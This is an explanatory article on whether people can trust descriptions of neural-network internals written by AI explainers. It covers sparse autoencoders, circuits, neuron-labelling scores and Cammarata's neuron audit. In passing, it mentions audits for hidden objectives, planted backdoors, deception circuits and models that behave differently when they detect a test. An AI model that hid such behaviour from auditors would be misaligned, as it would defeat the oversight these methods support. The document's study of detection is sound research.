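# Trusting interpretations of AI systems produced by other AI systems

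## What does it mean for one AI system to interpret another?

Interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts automatically. Developers design the procedure, but they do not choose what the finished weights compute, and mostly they do not know. For years researchers examined individual parts of a network by hand and wrote down what each part seemed to do. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge that manual inspection has become impractical at the size of current language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers therefore now use language models to write much of the description.

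One AI system interprets another when it takes in evidence about the other system, usually about its internal workings, and describes in ordinary language what happens there. Whether anyone should believe such a description depends on what it is about.

### Inside a network

To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a person thinks first of Texas and then of Austin. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for this capital and looked for the intermediate step inside the model.

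A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a long list of numbers for each one. The list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in:

*new list = old list + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP*

The attention heads mainly carry information from one token to another, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) mainly transforms the information at each token. The numbers the network computes as it processes an input are its *activations*. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

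A *neuron* is a single unit in a layer, and its activation is a single number. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret than a neuron that was active only for Texas would be. The usual explanation, still a hypothesis, is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts have to share dimensions. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions in the space of activations. Each feature is a pattern across many activations that stands for one property of the input. A "Texas" feature, for example, might be present at the word "Dallas" and absent at the word "Boston".

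To find features, researchers often train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). It receives an activation *h*, turns it into a list of coefficients *z*, most of them zero, and rebuilds *h* by adding up entries from a large learned dictionary *D*, each multiplied by its coefficient. Training minimises

‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the coefficients, which penalises using many entries at once, and the constant λ sets the weight of this penalty. The formula does not reward a dictionary for being readable by people. Its entries are numbered but not named, so a person or an AI system has to examine each one and decide what it stands for.

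A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. In the Dallas case, the researchers drew a graph of which features contributed to which, and a Texas feature became active before the model produced "Austin". Šekrst and Geld point out that such a graph is only a hypothesis about the path from question to answer. The researchers tested the hypothesis with an *intervention*. They suppressed the Texas feature and put a California feature in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento".

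If the graph had been wrong about the role of Texas, the swap would probably have had no effect or an unrelated one. The result is still limited because the features belonged to a replacement model, which the researchers had trained to imitate the original in a more legible form. An imitation can match the original's outputs while working differently inside. But the original model answered "Sacramento", so the test did not rest entirely on the imitation. Such interventions can show that a component is necessary (the behaviour fails without it) or sufficient (the behaviour survives when everything else is disabled). A component may pass one test and fail the other, since networks often have backup routes to the same answer.

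### Target, explainer, scorer and judge

In the Dallas experiment, people produced the explanation. When an AI system produces it, that system is the *explainer*, and the network under study is the *target model*. A *scorer* is an automatic procedure that rates the explanation's quality with a number. A *judge* is a language model used to assess whether an explanation is correct, is supported by the evidence, or means the same as a reference. These names vary, and *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) uses "subject model" for the target.

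One model can fill several roles in interpretation, such as target, explainer and judge. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, and then used GPT-4 again in scoring those explanations. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave the roles to different models. They took GPT-2 and several other small models as targets, used Claude Opus 4.1 as the explainer, and used GPT-5 as the judge to match each explanation to one that human researchers had published. The judge's verdict is also a language model's output, so it is as open to doubt as the explanation.

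Explainers also differ in how much they decide for themselves. In the simplest arrangement, a person chooses the experiments and gives the results to the explainer, which summarises them in one pass. An *interpretability agent* chooses and runs its own experiments. The agent that Haklay and colleagues built starts from initial measurements, proposes three to five hypotheses, requests further experiments to tell them apart, and repeats this until it commits to an answer.

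### What explainers produce

At the smallest scale, the explainer labels a single unit, such as a neuron or an SAE feature. It typically reads a sample of the passages on which the unit was most active and writes a phrase that covers them, such as "references to Texas" or "Python code that opens files". Researchers then search these labels to find units of interest. A researcher who searches for "deception" will miss a relevant feature if its label sounds harmless.

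An account of a circuit assigns a role to each component and describes how the components work together. For the Dallas question, the account might be that some features recognise the city, others retrieve its state, and others combine the state with the request for a capital. One circuit that Haklay and colleagues gave their agent contains 64 attention heads in a seven-billion-parameter model. Human researchers had sorted these heads into four groups by function. Such an account is a stronger claim than a set of labels, because it has to be right about the connections as well as the parts.

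A third product is the reading of an activation, which doesn't require a dictionary of features. An *activation reader* is a language model trained to take in the raw numbers at some point in the target and describe them or answer questions about them. Given the activation at the end of the Dallas question, it might write "a question about a state capital; Texas; the answer is probably Austin". Šekrst and Geld report that one such reader, applied to a model writing a rhyming couplet, described a plan at the line break to end the next line with "rabbit".

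Audit reports are the broadest kind of interpretation because they address a whole model, such as whether it has a hidden objective or a planted backdoor, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. Barez and colleagues sketch how an agent might look for concealed gender bias. The agent checks whether the activations carry information about gender in texts that do not mention it. If they do, it alters that information and checks whether the answers change, choosing the layers and token positions without human help. Some auditing agents work only from prompts and outputs. Audits often conclude that a model does not have the problem they looked for, and the strength of that conclusion depends on how much the agent searched. An agent that has examined only the highest-scoring components can report that it found no deception circuit among them, but it would have to search the rest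 of the model to conclude that there is none.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

All four products are written in fluent prose, which is a poor guide to whether they are true. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that researchers had often confused. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately represents how the model reached its output.

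An explainer's label can fit the passages it was given and still misdescribe the feature. Suppose, hypothetically, that a feature tracks basketball, and an explainer receives the twenty passages on which it was most active. All twenty are basketball reports, but they come from a collection heavy in Texan newspapers, and every one mentions Dallas, Houston or San Antonio. The explainer writes "references to Texas, especially its large cities". A reviewer who saw only those passages would find that the label is specific and fits them all. But the feature is also active on a report of a game in Boston, and it is inactive on a debate in the Texas legislature. If the feature is suppressed while the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model still answers "Austin".

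A label can also mislead when it describes a feature's activity perfectly. For example, a feature might be active on all text about Texas and on no other text, but not be used by any later layer. "Active on references to Texas" would then be true, but "the model uses this feature to work out the capital" would be false. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests the two kinds of claim separately. One test checks whether a neuron is active on all and only the inputs that the label picks out, and the other intervenes on the neuron to see whether it carries the concept through to the output. When these tests were applied to GPT-4's labels for neurons in a version of GPT-2, even the most confident labels had high error rates and little or no causal effect. OpenAI, which released the labels, had itself called them imperfect. The result shows that confident, readable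 labels can be wrong in practice, but it does not give the error rate of labels today, because it concerns an early explainer and single neurons, which are hard to sum up in a phrase.

Activation readers can also *confabulate*, which means presenting a false, specific claim as if they had read it from the target. For example, the reader of the Dallas activation might add that the person asking lives in Fort Worth. This detail would make the reading more vivid, but nothing in the text would show that it was invented.

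Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Human raters measure plausibility instead. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that claims to highlight the words behind a model's decision, but actually highlights random content words when the decision is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although every highlight was false. This argument applies to judging explanations by reading them, but people can still test them by experiment, as in the swap of Texas for California, where the evidence comes from the model's behaviour.

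Even experiments measure faithfulness only indirectly, because nobody can observe a model's decision process itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that the various tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so it will fail to match the model on some inputs, and Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking whether it is faithful enough for a given use. Haklay and colleagues came across an example in a small model, where human researchers had described one attention head as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before. On 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The name has some basis, but predictions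 that relied on it would be wrong more often than right.

### Too many to check, or too complex to check

An intervention like the one on Texas could reveal the flaw in the basketball label in minutes. Two obstacles prevent people from doing this for every label, and arguments about automated interpretability often treat them as one.

Sparse autoencoders extract features by the million, and labelling them has become very cheap. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 with the open model Llama 3.1 would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. A person who spent one minute on each label would need 25,000 hours, or more than twelve working years, and GPT-2 is tiny by present standards. A competent reviewer could still assess any single label by looking at fresh passages and running an intervention.

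Complexity is another obstacle, even for a single explanation. In experiments by Haklay and colleagues, the agent made about 14 tool calls for each component it analysed. At that rate, an explanation of the 64-head circuit rests on about 900 experimental results, and a reviewer must also check whether the parts fit together as described. Small systems can be hard to explain too. Barez and colleagues describe three successive teams' attempts to explain how networks learn group operations, a topic in abstract algebra. The second team found the first explanation incomplete, and the third found both earlier explanations incomplete. A network may also represent things that people have no word for, in which case an accurate explanation in English might be very long or might not exist.

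A remedy for one obstacle may not help with the other. When there are too many labels to read, a reviewer can check a sample and draw conclusions about the rest, but this does not work if the reviewer cannot tell whether any given account is right. Audit reports tend to have both problems, since a one-page conclusion about a model may depend on thousands of labels that nobody has read and a chain of experiments that nobody has followed.

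Most people who use a machine-made explanation will therefore not have verified it, and are much like people relying on testimony. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator in this position might take an explanation as the model's own account of itself, or take the absence of a damning explanation as clearing the model. People who refused to believe anything unverified would have to reject nearly all such explanations, along with most of what they reasonably accept from doctors, instruments and reference books. But if they believed whatever reads well, they would accept the basketball label. The question is what would make it reasonable to believe an explanation that they have not verified and perhaps never could.

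## Could humans do the interpreting instead?

Many doubts about machine-made explanations would not arise if people wrote the explanations themselves. Researchers who favour automation think that people cannot do this for frontier models, which are the most capable models at any given time. Their argument has three premises:

1. Some decisions about a frontier model require an explanation that covers most of what happens inside it.
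2. People cannot write such an explanation, because the model has too many parts, the parts interact in too many ways, and developers replace the model too soon.
3. AI systems can write one in the time available.

If this argument is right, anyone who bases such a decision on an explanation of the model will have to use one that AI systems wrote, because there will be no human alternative. That is not a reason to think the explanation will be true.

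### Parts, interactions and pace

In 2024 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, trained a sparse autoencoder with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its models at the time. If a person labelled one feature a minute, the work would take

34,000,000 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 567,000 hours

567,000 hours ÷ 2,000 hours per working year ≈ 283 person-years

At one minute per feature, a hundred people could finish in just under three years. But to catch a mistake like the basketball label, a reviewer would have to read fresh passages and run an intervention. If that took ten minutes per feature, the total would rise to about 2,800 person-years.

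Language models do the same job cheaply. At EleutherAI's estimated prices for GPT-2's features, 34 million labels would cost roughly $29,000 with Llama 3.1, or $193,000 with the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. EleutherAI also found that language models' explanations were similar to people's, so the cheaper labels are not obviously worse, though people and models could be making the same mistakes.

People would need even more time to interpret a whole current model, because Anthropic's dictionary covered only one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. For a hypothetical model with 60 layers and a dictionary of that size for each, one minute per feature comes to 17,000 person-years. Interpreting the connections would take longer still. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an introduction to the field for general readers, says a modern AI system has trillions of them,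 and a single trillion at a minute each would take more than eight million person-years. In Persuasion's interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, who studies neural networks at Northeastern University, says neuroscientists may need five years to look at a handful of neurons in a mouse, whereas computer scientists can record billions of signals from a network within minutes and then struggle to sift them.

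Labels for single features also leave out how the features work together. Thirty-four million features form about 578 trillion pairs. Most of those pairs probably do nothing together, but someone has to find the ones that do, and many computations involve far more than two features. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each token, using 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The researchers kept the most strongly active neurons, set the others to zero, and looked for the smallest share that raised the prediction error by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. A complete account of one predicted token therefore gets longer as models grow, even though it can leave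 out a larger share of the network.

AI systems may also be able to read things that people can hardly read at all, such as a network's raw weights. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* reports that Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his collaborators gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra other networks' weights. They claimed that Astra recognised from the weights alone that one network had learned to play the video game Pong. It also fixed a known bug in a small language model by editing its weights, which raised the model's score on a maths test sixfold. These networks were thousands of times smaller than Astra, so the results show little about interpreting frontier models. Fazl Barez, who was not involved, thinks Astra could probably do this only because its training included earlier experiments by people.

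Developers also replace models quickly. In October 2026 the blogger thezvi noted in *AI #192* that Google had announced Gemini 4 Carbon only two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon. Labelling 34 million features in two weeks would take about 7,000 people working full time. This is an extreme case, since nobody outside Google could use Carbon yet. A new version also does not always make old explanations useless. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared fine-tuned models with the versions they started from and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. Labels might therefore survive a modest update, although a model trained from scratch would need new ones.

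### Cammarata's audit of neurons

All of this assumes that networks are hard to read. Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they are much easier to read than he and most of the field had believed. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an AI startup, and began the 2023 project at OpenAI that had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2. He published the essay on 15 October 2026 and revised it on 30 October.

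Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that was active for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, but he now thinks it detects a V shape. He explains many neurons in language models differently, through what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and adds related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

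The original version of the essay gives estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

Auditors have to decide what counts as one job for a neuron. Cammarata lists several choices that affect the percentages, such as how weak an activation still counts and whether closely related idioms in two languages are one thing or two. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An automated tool can also misinterpret a neuron. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs because the tool looked only at the preceding text, but the neuron was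 often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata asks readers to treat the percentages as a broad indication, and says he kept them because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

The figures for GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, look even more dramatic, but they measure different things. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons in 2023. Working with current AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The 2023 figure counts the 5,203 neurons for which a machine-written explanation predicted activity closely enough to account for about half of the variation. The new figure counts neurons whose activity has one main theme, and a neuron can have a clear theme that predicts its exact activity poorly. Comparing 1.7% with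 the 90% for Qwen3-32B is even less valid, because the model differs as well as the measure. thezvi makes this point in *I Can See Everything* while praising the work.

A grader who is looking for a common theme may also find one that isn't there. In *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a favourable essay, Dean Ball imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and suggests that all of them are made in Italy. He means to show that a seemingly random list can have an order, but the example also shows how easily an ingenious reader, or a language model, could find a theme for almost any list. To test whether a theme is real, a grader can use it to predict how the neuron will respond to new cases. The V-shape reading does fairly well on this test, since the neuron it describes also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face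 or a snail's shell.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of this kind more systematically. The paper, which Cammarata co-wrote, appeared in November as a companion to the essay. AI research agents ran experiments on neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote a short description of each. A judge model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the other passages were random text. The researchers also switched neurons off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put in activations that the judge had simulated from the description. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. The descriptions also helped to produce texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

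These tests are better evidence than a grader's impression, but random text is an easy comparison. "References to Texas" would probably pass as a label for the basketball feature, because few random passages mention either Texas or basketball. The paper also concentrates on strong activations and concedes that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they do several unrelated jobs.

Work by other groups supports part of the claim. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output from a few learned features. Many of the learned features tracked single neurons, and the most active neurons were about as interpretable as the features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once in about 1% or fewer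 of the cases they sampled. They also describe a neuron that contributes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The existing automated description of when that neuron is active doesn't mention John, so a researcher relying on it would have missed what the neuron does.

Critics mostly accept that many neurons are readable but dispute how much this matters. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University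 considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' internals. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because someone could know what most neurons represent and still have almost no idea how they work together to produce the model's output.

If Cammarata is right, people could understand most individual parts of a network. They could even cover a small model by hand. At a minute per neuron, GPT-2 XL would take about two and a half person-years. For larger models, his programme depends on automation. He proposes that researchers test explanations with experiments "at agentic scale", and Ball expects AI agents to do much of the work. The audit therefore weakens the claim that networks are too tangled for people to understand, but it hardly affects the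 claim that large networks have too many parts for people to get through.

### Explaining only what a decision needs

A company that wants to know why its model started insulting customers doesn't need labels for 34 million features. If researchers can find the parts that produce the insults, a few people may be able to study those parts by hand. On this view, important decisions don't require an explanation of most of the model.

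Shone and Dunlap tried a version of this in their work on safety applications. They chose neurons based on what activates them and what they contribute to the output, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. For this, the researchers compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model to focus on what fine-tuning had changed.

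Even here, people did not do all the interpreting. Shone and Dunlap had either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search select the neurons, using automated descriptions among other evidence. A person can check the neurons on a shortlist, but will not see a relevant neuron that a bad description kept off it. Cammarata is sceptical of selecting neurons first for another reason. In passages that thezvi quotes, he argues that each explanation constrains its neighbours, as in a crossword, so mapping a whole network may be easier than extracting one vague concept such as deception. He calls the broader hope that such mapping might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative".

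Some decisions may not require an account of the model's internals. If an employer wants to know whether a model ranks women's applications lower, it can submit the same applications under men's and women's names and compare the rankings. Researchers who practise what they call pragmatic interpretability start from a concrete task like this and prefer the simplest method that works. *God Help Us* offers some support for this approach, reporting that when researchers tried to use maps of features for practical work such as detecting lies, the maps generally failed to beat simpler methods. One simple method is a linear probe, which in its most basic form averages a model's activations over many examples of a concept and uses the result as a direction to look for.

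Behavioural evidence is weakest for situations nobody has tested. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people wanted to look inside networks partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A model that behaves well on ten thousand test prompts might behave differently on a kind of prompt the testers did not think of, or it might be behaving well because it detects that it is being tested. But this objection also applies to explanations of neurons, since researchers derive those from a collection of texts.

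A different response is to build networks that are easier to read. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most of the weights to zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. Researchers can then delete the parts a task does not need, replacing their activations with averages, and the remaining circuit may be small enough to follow. Changing the architecture can also help. Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, and that ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share to 99–100% without changing the model's size or training data.

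*Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 random neurons based on the passages that activated it most, then used the description to sort 20 new passages, half of which activated the neuron. It sorted 86.6% of them correctly, where guessing would give 50%. This was a 43% improvement over an ordinary network with equally good predictions, which implies that the ordinary network scored about 61%. The neurons included one for loud noises and one for the moral at the end of a story. The gain is large, but a language model still interpreted the neurons. Sparse training also doesn't make models that were already trained in the ordinary way easier to interpret.

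### Claims that something is absent

These alternatives work best when someone is looking for a particular thing, but safety decisions often depend on whether a model lacks something. A researcher needs only one well-tested example to establish that a model sometimes plans to deceive its users, and can ignore the rest of the network. To rule out such planning, the researcher has to check the whole network.

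High coverage can still leave many parts of a model unexamined. In a hypothetical model with two million neuron poles, a 3% remainder, the middle of Cammarata's range for Qwen3-32B, would be 60,000 poles. Labelling those too would not be enough, because parts that look harmless separately can combine into something harmful. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. Nanda worries that researchers who understand part of a neuron's role will struggle to show that they have missed nothing.

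Interpretations also need to cover rare inputs. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied, and the average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This is good evidence that weak activations matter little for ordinary text. But some of them could be important in one conversation in a million while barely changing the average, and a hidden plan might appear only in those rare conversations.

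There may also be parts of a model that no human reader would recognise. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the hypothetical example of a direction in a model that tracks the entropy of a physical system. A researcher who had never studied thermodynamics could look at examples of it and see no pattern. An explainer with broader knowledge might find one, but the researcher could not easily confirm its label.

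Showing that a model lacks a specific behavior can take less than an explanation of most of the model. If changing the names on job applications never changes the rankings, then whatever the network does with gender makes no difference to those rankings, and nobody has to find the neurons involved. An explanation of most of the model is plausibly necessary when a decision depends on open-ended claims about harms and inputs that nobody has listed in advance, and people cannot write that explanation by hand.

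Chenhao Tan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, argues that automating explanation gains little unless researchers automate evaluation too. A language model might label 34 million features for tens of thousands of dollars, but a person working full time and spending one minute on each label would need 283 years to check them. This matters less when a researcher uses the labels only to find a few dozen promising neurons and then tests those by hand. It matters more when a researcher claims that a model lacks a certain feature, because the unchecked labels are then the evidence, and one wrong label could conceal that feature. Researchers who automate explanation to cover every feature therefore have to automate the checking as well, or judge millions of labels from the few that people have time to examine.

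## How does a language model label the parts of a network, and what do the scores measure?

In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to label GPT-2's neurons and to help score the labels. Most later methods keep these two steps and differ mainly in how they score. A label can score well for reasons that have little to do with whether it is right, so it matters what each kind of score measures.

### Explain, simulate, score

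OpenAI ran three steps on every neuron:

1. GPT-4 reads passages in which the neuron was active, with the activation written next to each token, and writes a short phrase describing what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 reads that phrase and some passages without their activations, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token. This step is the simulation.
3. A program correlates the simulated activations with the real ones, and the correlation is the label's score.

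If *aᵢ* is the real activation at token *i*, *sᵢ* is the simulated one, and *ā* and *s̄* are their averages, the score is

*r* = Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*sᵢ* − *s̄*) / √[Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)² × Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)²]

Anyone who knows what a neuron responds to should be able to predict its activity on unseen text, so the score compares simulated activations with real ones. A score of 1 means the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real ones, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

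By this measure, most of the labels were poor. More than 1,000 neurons had a label that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI found most of those neurons uninteresting. Labels written by people scored higher than GPT-4's. Scores were lower when the model being labeled was larger, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. Scores improved when a more capable model wrote the labels, or when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its label based on the neuron's responses to them.

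A low score is hard to interpret because the neuron might do several unrelated things, it might do one thing that people have no word for, or GPT-4 might have overlooked the pattern. High scores have different problems, though they look easier to interpret.

### A label that is too broad

Take the feature from earlier that tracks basketball but has the label "references to Texas". Suppose a test covers five tokens, and the simulator gives 10 to every token that it expects to activate the feature:

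| Token | Real activation | Simulated from "references to Texas" | Simulated from "basketball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "and" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Dallas", in a match report | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| "Austin", in a report on the legislature | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| "Houston", in a match report | 6 | 10 | 10 |

For the Texas label, the averages are 2.8 and 6, the numerator is 56, and the denominator is √(60.8 × 120) ≈ 85.4. The score is 56 / 85.4 ≈ 0.66, even though a third of the activations predicted from the label did not happen. The basketball label scores 84 / 85.4 ≈ 0.98.

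The two labels score differently only because of the "Austin" row. Without it, they lead to identical predictions and both score 0.98. So a label that is too broad can score lower for it only if the test includes text that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature.

OpenAI's tests seldom included such text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports that each score came from ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. A neuron might be active only on "2000" but have the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The label would be wrong about half of what it covers, but its score would drop only if "2001" appeared in one of the five random passages. If "2001" occurs in a fraction *p* of all passages, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, or roughly 5*p* for small *p*. If it occurs in one passage in a thousand, the test would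 miss the mistake more than 99% of the time.

Simulation also doesn't measure how a neuron affects the rest of the network. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might cause later layers to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. The label "active on full stops" would get the same score in both cases, because the score depends only on how the neuron's activations match the text.

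### Cheaper scores for sparse autoencoders

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to predict a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed asking the scorer simpler questions. An SAE feature is typically active in less than 0.01% of passages, so they argued that a good label should above all separate the passages where the feature is active from the rest.

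In *detection*, the scorer gets the label and a set of passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, the scorer gets passages with individual tokens marked and predicts whether those tokens activated the feature. A label that names the right word but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so it helps to use both.

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, with the open model Llama 3.1 70B as scorer. Detection would cost $588 and fuzzing $676. Simulation would cost $3,600 with a shortcut that providers of the leading closed models do not support, and $18,700 without it. Comparing numerical summaries of the label and the passages would cost about $50 and doesn't require a language model's judgement.

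The researchers compared the scores with human ratings of 81 labels. Fuzzing agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. The cheapest method reached only 0.32. But the raters judged how well each label described the passages they were shown. This is mostly what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, so the comparison shows that fuzzing can stand in for a human rater, but not that either is right about the model.

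Detection and fuzzing scores also depend on which active passages the explainer and scorer are given. Labels written from the strongest activations were concise and specific, but they fitted weaker activations less well. Labels written from examples across the whole range covered more of the feature's activity, but some were too vague to be useful. Testing only on the strongest passages would have hidden this trade-off.

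*Intervention scoring* addresses the feature's effects. The researchers let the target model write text twice, once normally and once while they intervene on the feature. The score measures how much more probable the scorer finds the label after reading the altered text:

*S* = average log *p*(label | text with the intervention) − average log *p*(label | normal text)

The interventions compared had to be equally strong, because a strong enough push can make the target model repeat one word, which anyone could describe. Intervening on one feature in the open model Gemma 2 9B made it write words to do with reputation, although no simple description of the feature's inputs fitted and its detection score was only 0.6. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some features that look meaningless from their inputs may make sense from their outputs.

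Another approach is to have a language model write new test passages. To evaluate a feature's description, *SAEExplainer* (2026) prompts a model to write varied sentences of 15 to 30 words that should strongly activate the feature if the description is correct. This would quickly show that the Texas label is wrong, since many of the sentences would have nothing to do with basketball. A label of "basketball in Texas" would still pass, because the model would write only sentences that match the label and never one about a game in Boston.

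### Agents that revise their labels

Current explainers can look for the missing counterexamples themselves. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that proposes several competing labels, writes prompts designed to tell them apart, and refines the labels using several scores. Given the basketball feature, such an agent could write one prompt about a match in Boston and another about a debate in the Texas legislature, then drop "Texas" based on the results. On Gemma 2 models and weight-sparse transformers, the paper reports better labels than those a model writes in a single pass.

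The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) keeps three hypotheses about each feature: what activates it, what it promotes or suppresses in the output, and what function connects the two. It changes the wording around an activating phrase to find out which conditions matter, and intervenes on the feature to test its hypothesis about the output. It also saves successful strategies to use on later features. Such agents can explain circuits as well as single features.

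These agents still decide what to revise partly from scores. An agent that keeps revising until its score stops rising will tend to settle on labels that score well, whether or not they are accurate, whereas a one-pass explainer gets a misleading score only by accident. If the score does not penalise overly broad labels, revision may produce more of them. Prompts that the agent writes to disprove its own label offer some protection, provided they include ones that would expose the error.

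### Precision, recall and causal effect

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found errors that OpenAI's scores had not revealed, even in the labels with the highest scores. The researchers sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences, and the researchers checked whether the neuron was active on them. They also collected text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fitted the label.

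The neurons were active on 64% of the text that fitted their labels (the precision), and the labels covered 50% of the text that activated the neurons (the recall). One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Among these 300 labels, higher OpenAI scores were not associated with fewer errors (the correlation was −0.1). This is weak evidence about the full range of scores, because all 300 labels came from the top of it.

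To test causal effect, the researchers gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", recorded a neuron's activation, and substituted it into a run on a different prompt. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should have changed to match. They found no evidence that neurons causally carried the concepts in their labels. Swapping one neuron would also have little effect if a concept were spread over hundreds of them, so the result may be due to the limited role of single neurons as much as to faults in the labels. But anyone who used these labels to choose a neuron to edit would probably have edited the wrong thing.

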